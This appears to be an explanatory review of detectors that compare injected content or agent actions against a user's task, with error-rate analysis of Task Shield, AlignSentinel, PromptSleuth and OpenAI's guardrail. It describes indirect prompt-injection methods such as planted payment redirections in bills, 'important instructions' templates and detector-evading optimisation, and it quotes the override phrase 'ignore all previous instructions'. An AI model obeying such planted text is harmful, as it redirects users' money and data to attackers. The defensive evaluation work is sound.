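# Detectors that compare injected content with a stated task: how reliable they are, and what audits of content moderation teach about testing them

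## What do these detectors do, and what counts as an error?

An AI agent is a large language model (LLM) connected to software tools, which let it carry out tasks as well as answer questions. To complete a user's request, it may search mail, read calendar entries, open web pages or make payments. Other people wrote much of the text it reads along the way. An indirect prompt injection is an instruction that one of these third parties plants in that text for the agent to follow. Greshake, Endres and colleagues (2023) introduced the concept in *Not what you've signed up for* and demonstrated attacks on Bing's GPT-4-powered chat and on code-completion engines.

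One defence against planted instructions is a detector, a separate classifier that examines what the agent reads or is about to do and raises an alarm if it looks suspicious. A content-only detector receives only the text. A task-comparing detector also receives the user's request and outputs whether the content or action fits it. This comparison can help because a planted instruction usually pulls the agent away from what the user wanted. How far anyone can rely on such a detector depends partly on its design and partly on how often attacks occur, because when they are rare, even a low false-alarm rate can produce more false alarms than real ones.

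### One task, from request to action

*AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) describes a simulated environment of mail, messaging, travel and banking tools for testing agents under attack. In one banking task, the user asks the agent to pay a bill saved as a text file. The software puts this request and descriptions of the available tools into the model's context, the running text from which the model produces each output. The model produces a tool call, which consists of a function's name and its arguments, to read the file. The software runs the function and appends the tool output, here the text of the bill, to the context. The model then uses the whole context to produce its next action, a payment with a recipient and an amount.

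An attacker's text reaches the agent through tool output. The sender of a bill, for example, writes the file that the agent reads, and could add a line telling it to send as much money as possible to another account, which is one of the attacker goals in AgentDojo's banking suite. LLMs operate directly on text and, as Debenedetti and colleagues point out, lack a formal way to distinguish instructions from data. The user's request and the sender's added line therefore enter the same context as the same kind of input. Longer tasks give an attacker more chances to insert text, and some AgentDojo tasks chain up to 18 tool calls.

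Injected text can also come from sources other than bills. Greshake and colleagues list public web pages and social media posts that a search will retrieve, code repositories, and emails sent to an assistant that processes the inbox. An attacker can hide the injection in an image, or split it by planting a short instruction to fetch a longer one from elsewhere. Greshake and colleagues also describe attackers who trick the user into copying planted text and pasting it into the chat. This is a particular problem for a task-comparing detector, because the attacker's words become part of the request that the detector compares everything else against.

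A developer can place a detector at several points in this loop. Liu (2026), in *Passing the Test You Trained On*, studies a detector placed between tool and model. It screens every tool output before it enters the context, and if it flags one, the deployment either drops that output or stops the task and asks a human. A detector can also sit between model and tool, where it examines each proposed action before the software executes it. Google's Chrome browser uses detectors in both positions. Parker (2025), in *Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome*, describes a classifier that checks every page the agent sees and a separate "User Alignment Critic" that can veto a proposed action. A third option is to run the detector after the session ends. Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki (2026), in *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents*, score the recorded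 trace of each finished session and send suspicious ones to an analyst, so even a correct alarm comes too late to prevent the hijack.

### Three questions a detector may answer

Detectors may check whether a text contains an instruction, whether the text fits the task, or whether the next action fits the task. Product pages and papers often use the word "detection" for all three, though the right answers can differ for the same event.

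A content-only detector can only check for instructions, which are common in harmless text. The bill itself contains a request for payment, which is an aligned instruction because it serves what the user asked for. The added line about another account is a misaligned instruction because it is meant to override the user's request. Grammar alone can't distinguish the two, so a detector needs information about what the user wanted or some other regularity it can use, such as attackers' stock phrases.

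Comparing text with the task supplies the missing information, but developers define "fit" differently. Liu gave an ordinary LLM the user's request and a single tool output, and asked whether the output contained an attempt to steer the assistant beyond the request. OpenAI's *Prompt Injection Detection*, a component that developers can add to their agents, applies a broader check. In an example from its documentation, a user asks for the weather in Tokyo and the tool returns the temperature and the user's bank balance. The check flags this output as misaligned even though it contains no instruction. A harmless database record with a few unnecessary fields could plausibly be flagged too, so a tester has to know which definition of fit a detector uses before counting its errors.

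A detector that checks the agent's next action can work without seeing the planted text. Meta's AlignmentCheck uses an LLM to check whether the latest action pursues a goal the user did not set, based on the user's request and the agent's actions so far. In the version that Abbasi and colleagues ran, the monitor received tool names and arguments but never the tool outputs. Chrome's critic likewise receives only metadata about the proposed action, and Parker argues that this prevents web content from poisoning it directly. Withholding content also leaves a monitor with less context. It has little to examine when an injection changes what the agent tells the user but not its tool calls, for example by slanting the summary of a document.

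If an email carries a planted instruction and the agent ignores it, a detector of injected text should raise an alarm, but a monitor of actions should not, since the agent did nothing wrong. This case is common. Among the recorded AgentDojo runs that Abbasi and colleagues used, 4,987 contained an attack that failed and 2,294 ended with the attacker's goal reached. Scoring both kinds of detector against one set of labels will therefore count thousands of correct results from one of them as errors.

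### What content moderation has to do with it

Social media platforms have had automated classifiers for much longer than agents have, and outside researchers have learned to audit them. An audit systematically evaluates how a model functions and where its behaviour causes problems. *Lost in Moderation* (Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues, 2025) audited five commercial services that score text for hate speech, using more than five million queries drawn from four datasets. The researchers could send inputs and record outputs but could not inspect the models (black-box access). They looked for over-moderation, where a service acts against permitted speech, and under-moderation, where it leaves prohibited speech in place.

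The comparison holds because in both content moderation and injection detection, the same words can be harmless or harmful depending on who says them and why. A slur is hate speech when an attacker uses it, but members of the targeted group may reclaim it among themselves. Counter-speech, which answers hate speech, often repeats its vocabulary. Similarly, the phrase "ignore all previous instructions" appears both in attacks and in lessons about them. Khodayari and colleagues (2026), in *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, searched 1.2 billion web addresses from the Common Crawl archive for 3,963 such phrases. They found 27,860 matches and, after grouping and manual inspection, kept 12,075 as real injections. Harmless matches typically came from tutorials, documentation, source-code examples and news articles. Because a list of phrases can't separate the two, their final test was whether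 the text functions as an instruction to an automated agent or only quotes, describes or explains one.

A task-comparing detector judges content against a request that one user has just written, whereas a moderation system applies a published policy, such as a platform's community guidelines, to everybody's posts. Auditors of moderation can label a collection of texts against the policy and reuse the collection to test another service. For a task-comparing detector, a text has no correct label without the request. An email that says "forward this to the accounts department" fits the request "deal with the invoices in my inbox" but not "tell me what came in today", so every test item must pair a request with content. A short request also omits much that a policy would spell out.

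Content moderation also has disputed categories. Hartmann and colleagues call hate speech a contested concept, and they had to adopt their own definition before they could count anything. Still, critics can read and dispute a written definition. It is harder to dispute what a user intended but never said, and the user may not have decided what they wanted.

### The error measures

Suppose an agent service screens 100,000 tool outputs, of which 100 contain an injection. The detector catches 98% of the injected outputs and wrongly flags 1% of the harmless ones. These figures are invented, but the detector's rates are close to those OpenAI reports for its check with the default model, which had a detection rate of 98.6% at a 1% false-positive rate on a synthetic test set.

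| | Detector flags it | Detector passes it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Injected output | 98 (true alarms) | 2 (misses) | 100 |
| Harmless output | 999 (false alarms) | 98,901 (correct passes) | 99,900 |
| Total | 1,097 | 98,903 | 100,000 |

The detection rate, also called recall or true-positive rate, is the share of harmful items that the detector flags, here 98 of 100. The false-negative rate is the share of harmful items it misses, here 2%. The false-positive rate (FPR) is the share of harmless items it flags, here 999 of 99,900, or 1%. Hartmann and colleagues treat a high false-positive rate as a sign of over-moderation and a high false-negative rate as a sign of under-moderation, so the two fields can use the same terms. The base rate is the share of all items that are harmful before any detector runs, 0.1% in the table. Precision is the share of flagged items that are harmful. Someone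 reviewing the alarms would find that 98 of 1,097, or about 9%, are correct.

Most detectors produce a score, and the developer sets a threshold above which a score counts as an alarm. A lower threshold catches more attacks but raises more false alarms. To compare detectors without choosing one threshold, researchers report the AUROC, the probability that a random harmful item scores higher than a random harmless one. It is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect ranking. Because the AUROC summarises all thresholds, it includes many that nobody would use. For an agent that mostly reads harmless text, a more informative measure is detection at a 1% false positive rate (FPR), the share of attacks caught when the threshold lets through 99% of harmless items. In OpenAI's results, the smallest model, gpt-4.1-nano, has an AUROC of 0.943 but a detection rate of zero at 1% FPR. Even detection at 1% FPR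 can be too high an estimate. Liu sets the threshold on the same harmless items used for the evaluation and acknowledges that this favours the detectors, since a deployment would have to fix the threshold in advance.

The two errors also have different consequences. A miss exposes the user to whatever the attacker wanted. Shire and Kim (2026) observe in *PIDS-Bench* that a false alarm from a filter in front of the model is final because the input never reaches the model, whereas a user can sometimes get around a chatbot's mistaken refusal by rephrasing. Ten false alarms for each true one may be tolerable if an alarm only adds a session to an analyst's list, but users are unlikely to accept that ratio if every alarm stops a task.

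### Rare attacks and the base rate

Leave the detector exactly as it is and change only the test set, so that half of the 100,000 outputs contain an injection. It now raises 49,000 true alarms and 500 false ones, and precision is about 99%. With b for the base rate, d for the detection rate and f for the false-positive rate, the general relation is:

precision = (b × d) / (b × d + (1 − b) × f)

When b is small, precision depends mainly on f. At a base rate of 0.1%, the example detector would need to cut its FPR from 1% to about 0.1% for even half of its alarms to be correct. Raising its detection rate from 98% to 100% would barely change precision.

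Psychologists call ignoring this effect the base-rate fallacy. *PreAct-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for monitors that try to predict harmful behaviour by LLMs, accounts for the effect by reporting precision at an assumed base rate of 8%. *PreAct-Bench* takes that figure from studies of malicious queries that users type into chatbots, and acknowledges that it is only a proxy. At 8%, the example detector would be right in about nine alarms out of ten, so the same detector can look excellent or useless depending on the base rate chosen.

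Published tests mostly use a share of attacks that makes detectors look better. Abbasi and colleagues examined eleven evaluations of detectors that work on agents' recorded actions. In the test sets that contained both normal and anomalous items, attacks or other anomalies made up between 16.5% and 86.3% of the total, and none of the evaluations varied that share. The search was not a systematic review, so there may be exceptions. They then trained their own detectors and calculated their precision if 2% of sessions were hijacked. A detector with an AUROC of 0.879 would have a precision of 7.6%, or about twelve false alarms for every true one. If 0.1% of sessions were hijacked, its precision would be 0.4%.

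Nobody knows the real base rate for agents in general. On the open web, Khodayari and colleagues found 12,075 validated injections on 9,676 pages, or roughly eight pages in every million. At that rate, the example detector would raise more than 1,200 false alarms for each true one. The count surely understates the total number of injections, because a search for known phrases misses new wording. Agents also don't open pages at random, and the rate in a mailbox that someone has chosen to attack will be quite different. But many of the injections in the count come from site owners who want to keep crawlers off their content, not to steal money.

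Although plain phrase matching is one of the crudest content-only detectors, it was right in 43% of its matches on the same corpus, a far higher share than the example detector would achieve. The share was high because phrase matching flagged very few harmless pages, about nine in a million. Its detection rate is unknown because nobody can count the injections it missed.

The formula treats the FPR as a fixed property of the detector, but the FPR depends on which harmless sessions the testers used, and it means little without knowing that. The detector with the AUROC of 0.879 flagged 11.8% of ordinary harmless sessions but 38.7% of hard negatives, which are harmless sessions that resemble attacks. Abbasi and colleagues calculate that its precision at a 2% attack rate would range from 11.7%, if all harmless sessions were ordinary, down to 3.9%, if all were hard negatives.

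### False alarms add up over a task

The more tool outputs an agent reads, the more likely the detector is to raise at least one false alarm. If each harmless output has the same probability of a false alarm (FPR) and the errors are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm in n harmless outputs is 1 − (1 − FPR)ⁿ, which is about 18% for 20 outputs and an FPR of 1%. If the deployment stops or drops whatever the detector flags, nearly one harmless task in five fails. Liu counts a harmless task as blocked if the detector flags any of its tool outputs. Keeping blocked tasks below 1% over 20 outputs would require an FPR of about 0.05% per output.

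Liu's measurements allow a rough check of the formula. He replayed the correct tool calls for 97 AgentDojo tasks with no attack present and obtained 339 harmless outputs, about 3.5 per task. ProtectAI v2, an open detector, flagged 30.1% of these outputs and would have blocked 69.1% of the tasks. The formula gives 71% if every task has 3.5 outputs. On τ-bench, a benchmark that simulates customer service for a shop and an airline, the same detector flagged 66.9% of outputs and would have blocked 80.3% of tasks. The formula gives 92%, based on about 2.3 outputs per task.

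Unequal task lengths explain some of that gap. Clustering of errors probably explains some too, because it is doubtful that errors on software-generated text are independent. In one of Liu's examples, a user asks the agent to change a password and pay a bill, the tool returns the message "Password updated.", and the detector PIGuard gives this confirmation the maximum score of 1.00, as it presumably will every time. When errors cluster like this, fewer tasks fail than the formula predicts, but the same chores keep failing for the same users, and retrying does not help.

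### What zero errors can prove

If a test finds no errors in n independent trials, the true error rate could still be as high as about 3/n, at 95% confidence. This bound comes from setting (1 − p)ⁿ, the chance of seeing no errors when the true rate is p, equal to 5% and solving for p. It also applies to misses, so a detector that catches all 50 attacks in a test may still miss up to about 6% of attacks of that kind.

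One of Abbasi and colleagues' detectors flagged none of 825 harmless sessions, and they report its FPR as at most 0.4% rather than zero, in line with 3/825. Its measured precision at a 2% attack rate was 100%, but with an FPR of 0.4% it could be as low as 77%. Liu found two detectors that flagged none of the 339 harmless AgentDojo outputs. Their FPR could still be almost 0.9% (3/339), and at that rate a task with 20 outputs would fail about one time in six. The true uncertainty is wider, because the outputs come from 97 tasks in four simulated applications and resemble one another, so they aren't independent. A developer who wants evidence that a detector meets the 0.05% FPR needed for long tasks would have to test it on around 6,000 independent harmless outputs with no false alarms.

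## How do detectors compare content with the task, and what do their makers report?

The simplest detectors give an LLM the request and the content and ask it whether the content fits the request. Some researchers instead train a small classifier on signals from inside the agent's own model, and others summarize the intent of each text in a few words and compare the summaries. Developers of all three designs have published test results, but some of the best results are due in large part to how the developers built the test.

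### Language models as judges

*The Task Shield* (Jia, Wu and colleagues, 2025) describes a detector that follows an agent's whole conversation. When the user writes a request, an LLM splits it into a list of tasks. For example, if the user asks how many appointments they have on 15 May and wants a summary of each, the LLM lists two tasks: find the number of appointments and get their descriptions. The LLM then extracts directives, which are single actionable instructions, from everything that follows, including the agent's replies and the tool outputs. It is prompted to extract even nested and implicit instructions and to rewrite questions as commands, because any directive it misses is never compared with the user's tasks.

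A second prompt sets one directive e beside each user task t and requests a score s(e, t) between 0 and 1. A score of 1 means that the directive directly completes the task, and 0 means that it contributes nothing. Values in between are for reasonable intermediate steps. Task Shield adds the scores over the user's task list T:

S(e) = Σ s(e, t), over all t in T

It treats the directive as misaligned only if its score, S(e), is 0. If the user wants to book a meeting room, a call that checks room availability should score high even though it books nothing. An injected line telling the agent to email a stranger should score 0. Jia and colleagues adopted graded scores because a yes-or-no question sometimes led the LLM to reject legitimate preparatory steps.

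The zero rule is lenient because a directive passes if it gets a non-zero score against any one task. A request with many parts therefore gives an injected directive more chances to resemble something the user wanted. The judge's prompt also contains a sample answer that gives a directive 0.5, which is enough to pass, while describing it as unnecessary or unrelated to the primary task.

Task Shield checks tool calls with a separate prompt, which gives the judge the function's name and arguments and instructs it to score 0 if the arguments don't match the request. For example, an email to Bob scores 0 if the user asked to email Alice. Task Shield blocks a misaligned call and prompts the agent to reconsider. When it finds a misaligned directive in a tool output, it passes on the whole output with a warning that quotes the directive and a reminder of the user's tasks. A false alarm here does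 less harm than it would with a filter that drops the output, since the agent still receives the text.

OpenAI's guardrail makes a single judgement, whereas Task Shield makes many. It runs before the software executes a tool call and again after the tool returns its output. In another version of OpenAI's Tokyo weather example, the agent proposes two calls, one to a weather function and one that wires $1,000 to an unknown recipient. The check before execution stops the transfer because the transfer is unrelated to the weather. By default, the judge model receives up to ten turns of the conversation, along with the call or output being checked. It returns a yes-or-no flag and a confidence between 0 and 1, and the guardrail raises an alarm if the confidence reaches a threshold that the developer sets (0.7 in the sample configuration). OpenAI's criteria exempt reasonable but suboptimal actions,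 partial answers and refusals.

Both designs leave "fit" largely to the judge's discretion. *AgentWatcher* (2026) describes a monitor whose prompt defines fit in numbered rules. The judge receives the target task and the untrusted text. Under the rules, injections include requests for work beyond the task, questions unrelated to it, and changes to the output format that take control away from the task. The judge reasons first, then answers either "no" or "yes" and quotes the injected instructions if the answer is yes. A person reviewing an alarm can look up the quoted text and dispute the rule. The rule against extra work is still broad enough to flag a helpful suggestion in a harmless document.

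### What Task Shield achieved on AgentDojo

Jia and colleagues tested Task Shield in AgentDojo's simulated applications. The strongest attack was a note, marked as important, that told the agent to do something else before its real task. It succeeded 47.69% of the time against an undefended agent running on GPT-4o. With Task Shield, the rate fell to 2.07%, and the share of user tasks completed under attack rose from 50.08% to 69.79%. Attacks on the defended agent succeeded most often in banking, at 6.25%.

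They also tried parts of the system separately, using the smaller GPT-4o-mini in AgentDojo's workplace messaging suite:

| Version | User tasks completed, no attack | User tasks completed under attack | Attacks that succeed | Median time per conversation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 66.67% | 48.57% | 57.14% | 6 s |
| Check tool calls only | 66.67% | 52.38% | 7.62% | 39 s |
| Check tool outputs only | 71.43% | 63.80% | 4.76% | 19 s |
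| Check both | 66.67% | 50.48% | 0.95% | 63 s |
| Check both, without the reminder of the user's tasks | 52.38% | 43.80% | 3.80% | not reported |

Checking only tool outputs gave most of the protection in less than a third of the full system's running time, and Jia and colleagues recommend it when resources are limited. They ran each task only once and took the undefended results from AgentDojo's published data, so differences of a few points mean little. The attacks were fixed templates that predate Task Shield. An attacker who knew the zero rule could try to phrase an injection as a step towards the user's goal. Jia and colleagues acknowledge that adversarial probing could make the extraction or scoring fail.

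Task Shield's makers don't report a false-positive rate. The nearest substitute is the share of tasks that agents completed with no attack present, which on GPT-4o was 73.20% with Task Shield and 69.07% without it. Task Shield also reminds the agent of the user's tasks, which may have helped enough to hide any harm from false alarms. A rival defence that only repeats the user's prompt raised the same figure to 84.54%.

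The last row of the table supports that suspicion. Without the reminder, the agent completed 11 of 21 attack-free tasks, compared with 14 when it had no defence. The difference could be chance. But with no attack present, every intervention was either a false alarm or a correction of the agent's own mistake, and the corrections evidently didn't make up for the false alarms.

### Reading the comparison from the model's attention

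A judge decides from the text whether an instruction serves the task, whereas *AlignSentinel* (Yuqi Jia, Wang and colleagues, 2026) looks for the answer in the internal workings of the agent's model. (Feiran Jia, a different researcher, led the work on Task Shield.) The paper's motivating example is a writing assistant that calls a grammar-checking tool. The tool returns advice such as "simplify complex sentences", which is phrased as a command but is what the user needs. A detector that looks for instructions of any kind would flag it.

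AlignSentinel therefore sorts inputs into three classes relative to a higher-priority instruction, which for a tool output is the user's request: those with misaligned instructions, those with aligned instructions, such as the grammar advice, and those with no instructions, such as a list of search results. Only the misaligned class counts as an attack. Separating the two harmless classes during training is meant to keep the classifier from flagging an input just because it contains an instruction.

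The features come from attention. When an LLM processes a token (a word or part of a word), it draws on earlier tokens with varying weights. Each layer has several "heads" that compute their own weights in parallel. Yuqi Jia and colleagues observed that tokens in misaligned content put less weight on the user's request than tokens in harmless content do. For token i of the content and token j of the request, they collect the weights from all L layers and H heads into a vector z(i, j) with L × H entries. In a model with 32 layers of 32 heads, each pair of tokens yields 1,024 numbers. A tool output of 200 tokens and a request of 20 would produce 4,000 such vectors, which the classifier has to reduce to one verdict.

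The first variant, Avg-first, averages the vectors and then classifies the result. With |x| tokens in the content and |s| in the request, it computes:

z̄ = (1 / (|x| × |s|)) × Σ z(i, j)

A small neural network turns z̄ into a probability for each class. The second variant, Enc-first, passes every vector through an encoder, the first two layers of the network, before it averages:

h̄ = (1 / (|x| × |s|)) × Σ f(z(i, j))

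The order matters because averaging hides local peaks. Suppose one head has the weights 0.1, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1 over four token pairs in one text, and 0.4, 0, 0 and 0 in another. Both average 0.1, so Avg-first produces the same value for both texts on that head. If an encoder first subtracts 0.2 from each weight and sets negative results to zero, the first text's weights all become 0 and the second's become 0.2, 0, 0 and 0. The averages are then 0 and 0.05. An injected sentence in a long document affects only a small part of the token pairs, so keeping these local differences should help detect it.

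AlignSentinel needs the model's attention weights. Its developers used three open models, Qwen3-8B, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B. A company that uses a closed model through an online interface normally doesn't get the attention weights, so it would have to run an open model alongside as the detector.

### How far AlignSentinel's low error rates reach

Existing test sets contained few or no aligned instructions, so Yuqi Jia and colleagues built a new benchmark from agents, user requests, harmless tool outputs and malicious instructions that GPT-4o invented. It covers eight domains, such as coding and shopping, with ten fictional agents in each. They trained a detector for each domain on eight agents and tested it on the other two. For injections in tool outputs, this gave 400 misaligned and 400 harmless test items per domain.

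The table shows error rates with Qwen3-8B as the underlying model. The IHEval benchmark comes from another research group, while OpenPromptInjection comes from an earlier paper that Yuqi Jia and another AlignSentinel developer co-wrote.

| Test | Avg-first: FPR / misses | Enc-first: FPR / misses |
|---|---|---|
| Own benchmark, tool outputs, range over eight domains | 0–1% / 0–1% | 0% / 0–1% |
| Own benchmark, trained on coding, entertainment, shopping and teaching, tested on the other four domains | 0% / 2% | 0% / 1% |
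| Own benchmark, the same split reversed | 4% / 0% | 0% / 0% |
| IHEval, tool use | 0% / 0% | 0% / 0% |
| IHEval, rule following | 8% / 14% | 3% / 4% |
| OpenPromptInjection | 3% / 0% | 0% / 4–5% |

The zeros are rounded, and each comes from a fairly small test. Even if a detector flagged none of 400 independent harmless items, its true FPR could plausibly be as high as about 0.75%, fifteen times the 0.05% that a long task requires. The published averages over all eight domains are also too high to be consistent with the results for individual domains. For Avg-first on tool outputs, the average FPR is 2% and the average miss rate is 4%, though neither rate exceeds 1% in any domain. The averages may include confusions between the two harmless classes, which would fit the reported accuracy of 96%, but the researchers don't define the two rates that way.

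A more serious doubt is whether the classifier learned to compare content with the request. One rival detector in the comparison is a text classifier trained on the same data, and the researchers say it receives the tool output without the request. In four of the eight domains, its error rate was zero to two decimal places, so a detector can separate attacks from harmless content in those domains by wording alone.

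The published samples suggest why. The aligned instructions are mild tips, such as trying a coupon at checkout, while one of the misaligned outputs begins by inviting the model to role-play a resale scam. Attention to the request may well help in the harder domains, where the text classifier missed up to 17% of attacks and AlignSentinel missed at most 1%. But a benchmark with forceful aligned instructions and politely worded attacks would test alignment better.

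The cross-domain results have a similar limit. Moving a detector from coding and shopping to messaging and web tasks changes the topic, but GPT-4o wrote the examples in both groups. When the researchers trained on the second group of domains and tested on the first, Enc-first had an FPR of at most 3% for any of the three models, while Avg-first reached 8%. Accuracy over all three classes was lower, between 90% and 98% for tool outputs, mostly because the classifier confused aligned with non-instruction inputs, an error that neither raises an alarm nor lets an attack through.

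IHEval is better evidence because other researchers wrote it. The detector made almost no errors on IHEval's tool-use items. Its error rates were higher on the rule-following items, where the user's own message may conflict with the developer's standing instructions. Yuqi Jia and colleagues attribute the higher rates to a difference in style, because IHEval's standing instructions are often a single constraint such as "no commas", whereas their own describe an agent with several constraints.

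Results on a sample of 100 examples from OpenPromptInjection depended heavily on the underlying model. With Llama-3.1-8B, Avg-first wrongly flagged 15% of harmless inputs and Enc-first flagged 6%. If the 6% rate held for tool outputs in general and errors were independent, about 71% of harmless tasks with 20 outputs would trigger at least one false alarm.

The researchers also simulated an attacker who optimises the injected text over 50 steps, aiming both to control the model and to lower the detector's confidence. The detector's miss rate rose from zero to between 5% and 8%, while the attack's success against the undefended model fell from 41–49% to 17–20%. They conclude that an attacker must give up some effectiveness to avoid detection. However, an attacker who followed their printed formula would make the injection easier to detect. The formula has the attacker minimise a sum that includes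 −log p, where p is the detector's probability for the misaligned class, and −log p falls as p rises. This may be a misprint, but if the code contains the same sign, the test provides little evidence about attackers who try to evade the detector.

### Comparing intents rather than wording

Attackers can reword an injection endlessly, but they still need the model to do something its operator didn't authorise. *PromptSleuth* (Wang, Zhang and Gu, 2025) therefore compares summaries of tasks rather than their original wording. An LLM summarises each task in two to five words, so a long paragraph might become "send API token". It summarises the text that defines the permitted work in the same way, perhaps as "email management". The LLM then labels each pair of summaries related or unrelated, and a task unrelated to the permitted work counts as an injection.

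PromptSleuth takes the permitted task mainly from the system prompt, which contains the developer's standing instructions, and treats the user's input as the suspect text. It is designed more for malicious customers than for emails from strangers, although it was also tested on AgentDojo.

Their description contains two different decision rules. The algorithm treats a task as suspicious if it is unrelated to all the others, but the simplified prompt tells the LLM to report an injection if any pair is unrelated. If an assistant is allowed to manage email and calendars, and a user asks it to reply to a message, the request is related to email but not to calendars. The algorithm would pass it, but an LLM following the prompt literally would flag it.

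Short summaries can also omit the detail that distinguishes an injection from the user's task. Wang and colleagues give the example of booking the cheapest hotel and booking the most expensive one, which AgentDojo treats as a user task and an injection, but which can both be summarized as "book hotel". The same problem would affect the agent that pays a bill from a file. "Pay the bill" and "send money to this other account" are both payments, and a five-word summary loses the recipient and amount first. Task Shield's check on tool calls does compare the recipient and amount, but only once the agent has proposed the payment.

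The error rates depend heavily on which LLM writes the summaries. On PromptSleuth's own benchmark, the detector wrongly flagged 14.46% of harmless inputs with GPT-4.1-mini and 0.08% with GPT-5-mini, and missed fewer than 0.1% of attacks with either model. Wang and colleagues traced GPT-4.1-mini's false alarms to passages of data that look like tasks, which it summarised as if someone had requested them. Switching to GPT-5-mini helped much less on AgentDojo, where the false positive rate fell only from 2.85% to 2.40% and the miss rate from 5.30% to 3.40%.

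Wang and colleagues nevertheless recommend GPT-4.1-mini as the best balance of speed, accuracy and cost. It made no errors when they compared models on a random sample of 100 benchmark items, 57 of them harmless. At an FPR of 14.46%, the chance of no false alarms in 57 harmless items is about one in 7,000, so the sample or the set-up must have differed from the full test. The low miss rate also doesn't justify their inference that an alarm is almost always correct, because precision also depends on the FPR and the base rate.

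### How a good ranking can go with zero detection

OpenAI reports 98.6% detection at a 1% false positive rate for its default model, gpt-4.1-mini. It tested the model on 1,000 conversations that it generated internally, half of which contain something misaligned. In the published example, a user asks for a meeting with a colleague, and the agent also calls a function that retrieves bank accounts. An attacker who wanted to avoid notice would choose something closer to the task, so the result probably reflects how well the detector catches conspicuous attacks more than careful ones.

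In this test, gpt-4.1-nano could combine an AUROC of 0.943 with zero detection at a 1% FPR because it caught 80% of the attacks at an FPR just above that limit. This follows from the test's other figures. There were 500 harmless conversations, so a 1% FPR allows five false alarms. When the model caught 80% of the attacks, its precision was 98.2%, which means about 400 true alarms and seven or eight false ones, an FPR of roughly 1.5%.

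Tied scores would produce such a jump. An LLM that states its confidence as a number tends to reuse a few round values. Suppose it gave the maximum score of 1.0 to 400 attacks and seven harmless conversations. No threshold can separate items with the same score, so even the strictest threshold that flags anything raises seven false alarms, which exceeds the limit. To stay within the limit, the detector would have to flag nothing. The AUROC would barely fall, because a randomly chosen harmless conversation has only a 1.4% chance of being one of the seven, and the attack still scores higher in nearly all comparisons.

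A model that scores zero at 1% FPR may therefore still have flagged some conversations as suspicious, but a developer can't get a slightly lower false-alarm rate from it by accepting a few more misses. When gpt-4.1-nano caught 95% of attacks, its precision fell to 69.5%, which works out at about 208 false alarms, or 42% of the harmless conversations.

OpenAI has since moved its documentation to new sites, and the OpenAI page for Python developers describes a different test. It has 1,046 conversations from AgentDojo, of which 949 count as attacks, and 537 synthetic attacks. Detection by the default model at a 1% FPR is now zero:

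| Judge model | AUROC, older test | Detection at 1% FPR, older test | AUROC, newer test | Detection at 1% FPR, newer test | Median time per check |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-5 | 0.9997 | 99.8% | 0.9931 | 58.45% | 4.0 s |
| gpt-5-mini | 0.9998 | 99.8% | 0.9536 | 0% | 5.9 s |
| gpt-4.1 | 0.9990 | 99.8% | 0.9794 | 0% | 1.7 s |
| gpt-4.1-mini (default) | 0.9930 | 98.6% | 0.9865 | 0% | 1.5 s |
| gpt-4.1-nano | 0.9431 | 0% | not listed | not listed | 1.2 s |

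The drop is less alarming than it looks because the newer test has only 97 harmless conversations. A single false alarm would be a false positive rate (FPR) of 1.03%, so the 1% limit allows none. The default model detects 95% of the attacks at 99.86% precision, which corresponds to two false alarms, or an FPR of about 2%. The test is too small to measure performance at a 1% FPR, since even a detector with no false alarms on it could have a true FPR of around 3%.

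The newer page reports high precision partly because 94% of its test conversations are attacks. If only one conversation in a thousand were an attack and the error rates stayed the same, only about 4% of the default model's alarms would be correct. The AgentDojo attacks all use the "important instructions" template, which Feiran Jia and colleagues found to be the strongest, so a high detection rate on them is little evidence that the detector would catch attacks worded differently.

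The default model takes a median of 1.48 seconds per check, and one check in twenty takes longer than 2.56 seconds. The guardrail runs before and after each tool call, so a task with ten calls needs about 20 checks, which adds roughly 30 seconds if they run one after another. With gpt-5, the only model to detect anything at a 1% false positive rate on the newer test, the delay would be about 80 seconds.

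OpenAI now leaves the judge's written explanation off by default and reports that this cuts median latency by 40% on average with no loss of detection. Similarly, Wang and colleagues found that requiring explicit reasoning in PromptSleuth raised the average response time from 1.35 to 2.32 seconds and GPT-4.1-mini's miss rate from zero to 14.9%. With the explanation off, a person who reviews an alarm sees a flag and a confidence score, but not the judge's evidence for either.

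## How often are detectors wrong on the text that agents actually read?

Much of the text that an agent's detector screens is routine, such as database records, calendar entries and one-line confirmations that a tool ran successfully. Developers often test on LLM-generated examples instead. In an October 2026 preprint, Liu tested fifteen released detectors, and two general-purpose LLMs prompted to compare content with the task, on tool outputs from two simulated agent environments. False-positive rates ranged from 0% to over 90%, and detectors that caught most attacks on one benchmark often caught few on another. Liu, the sole author, discloses that he used Claude, an AI assistant, to write the code, run the experiments and draft the paper. He has published the scripts so others can check the numbers.

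### Replaying tasks without a language model

For each task, AgentDojo and τ-bench include the sequence of tool calls that solves it. Liu executes those calls directly, with no LLM and no attack present, and records each output exactly as an agent would receive it. Nobody has planted anything in the simulated data, so every output is harmless and any alarm a detector raises is false. If the outputs came from running an agent instead, the agent might choose different calls each time or make mistakes, and somebody would have to judge every output by hand.

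For the injected outputs, he places an attack wherever a third party could write in the simulated data, replays the same calls and compares each output with its clean version. He labels an output as injected if it changed and harmless if it didn't. He first tried searching for the attack text, but AgentDojo formats outputs as YAML, a plain-text format for structured data that breaks long lines in new places. The search therefore labelled every output containing the multi-line "important instructions" attack as harmless, so correct alarms on those outputs would have been counted as false.

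τ-bench has no built-in attacks. Liu added them to product names, which a seller on a marketplace would write, using instructions from InjecAgent, an attack collection by another research group. The third benchmark, BIPIA, plants instructions in emails, tables and answers to programming questions. BIPIA's makers divide its attacks into a training half and a test half, and the main results use only the test half.

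| Test set | Harmless items | Injected items |
|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo, clean replay of 97 tasks | 339 | none |
| AgentDojo, three attack templates | 585 | 432 |
| AgentDojo, five other attack templates | 975 | 720 |
| τ-bench, 675 tasks | 1,533 | 584 |
| BIPIA, test-half attacks | 1,200 | 2,435 |
| Ordinary text (software READMEs, business emails, educational web pages) | 7,504 | none |

### False alarms on harmless tool outputs

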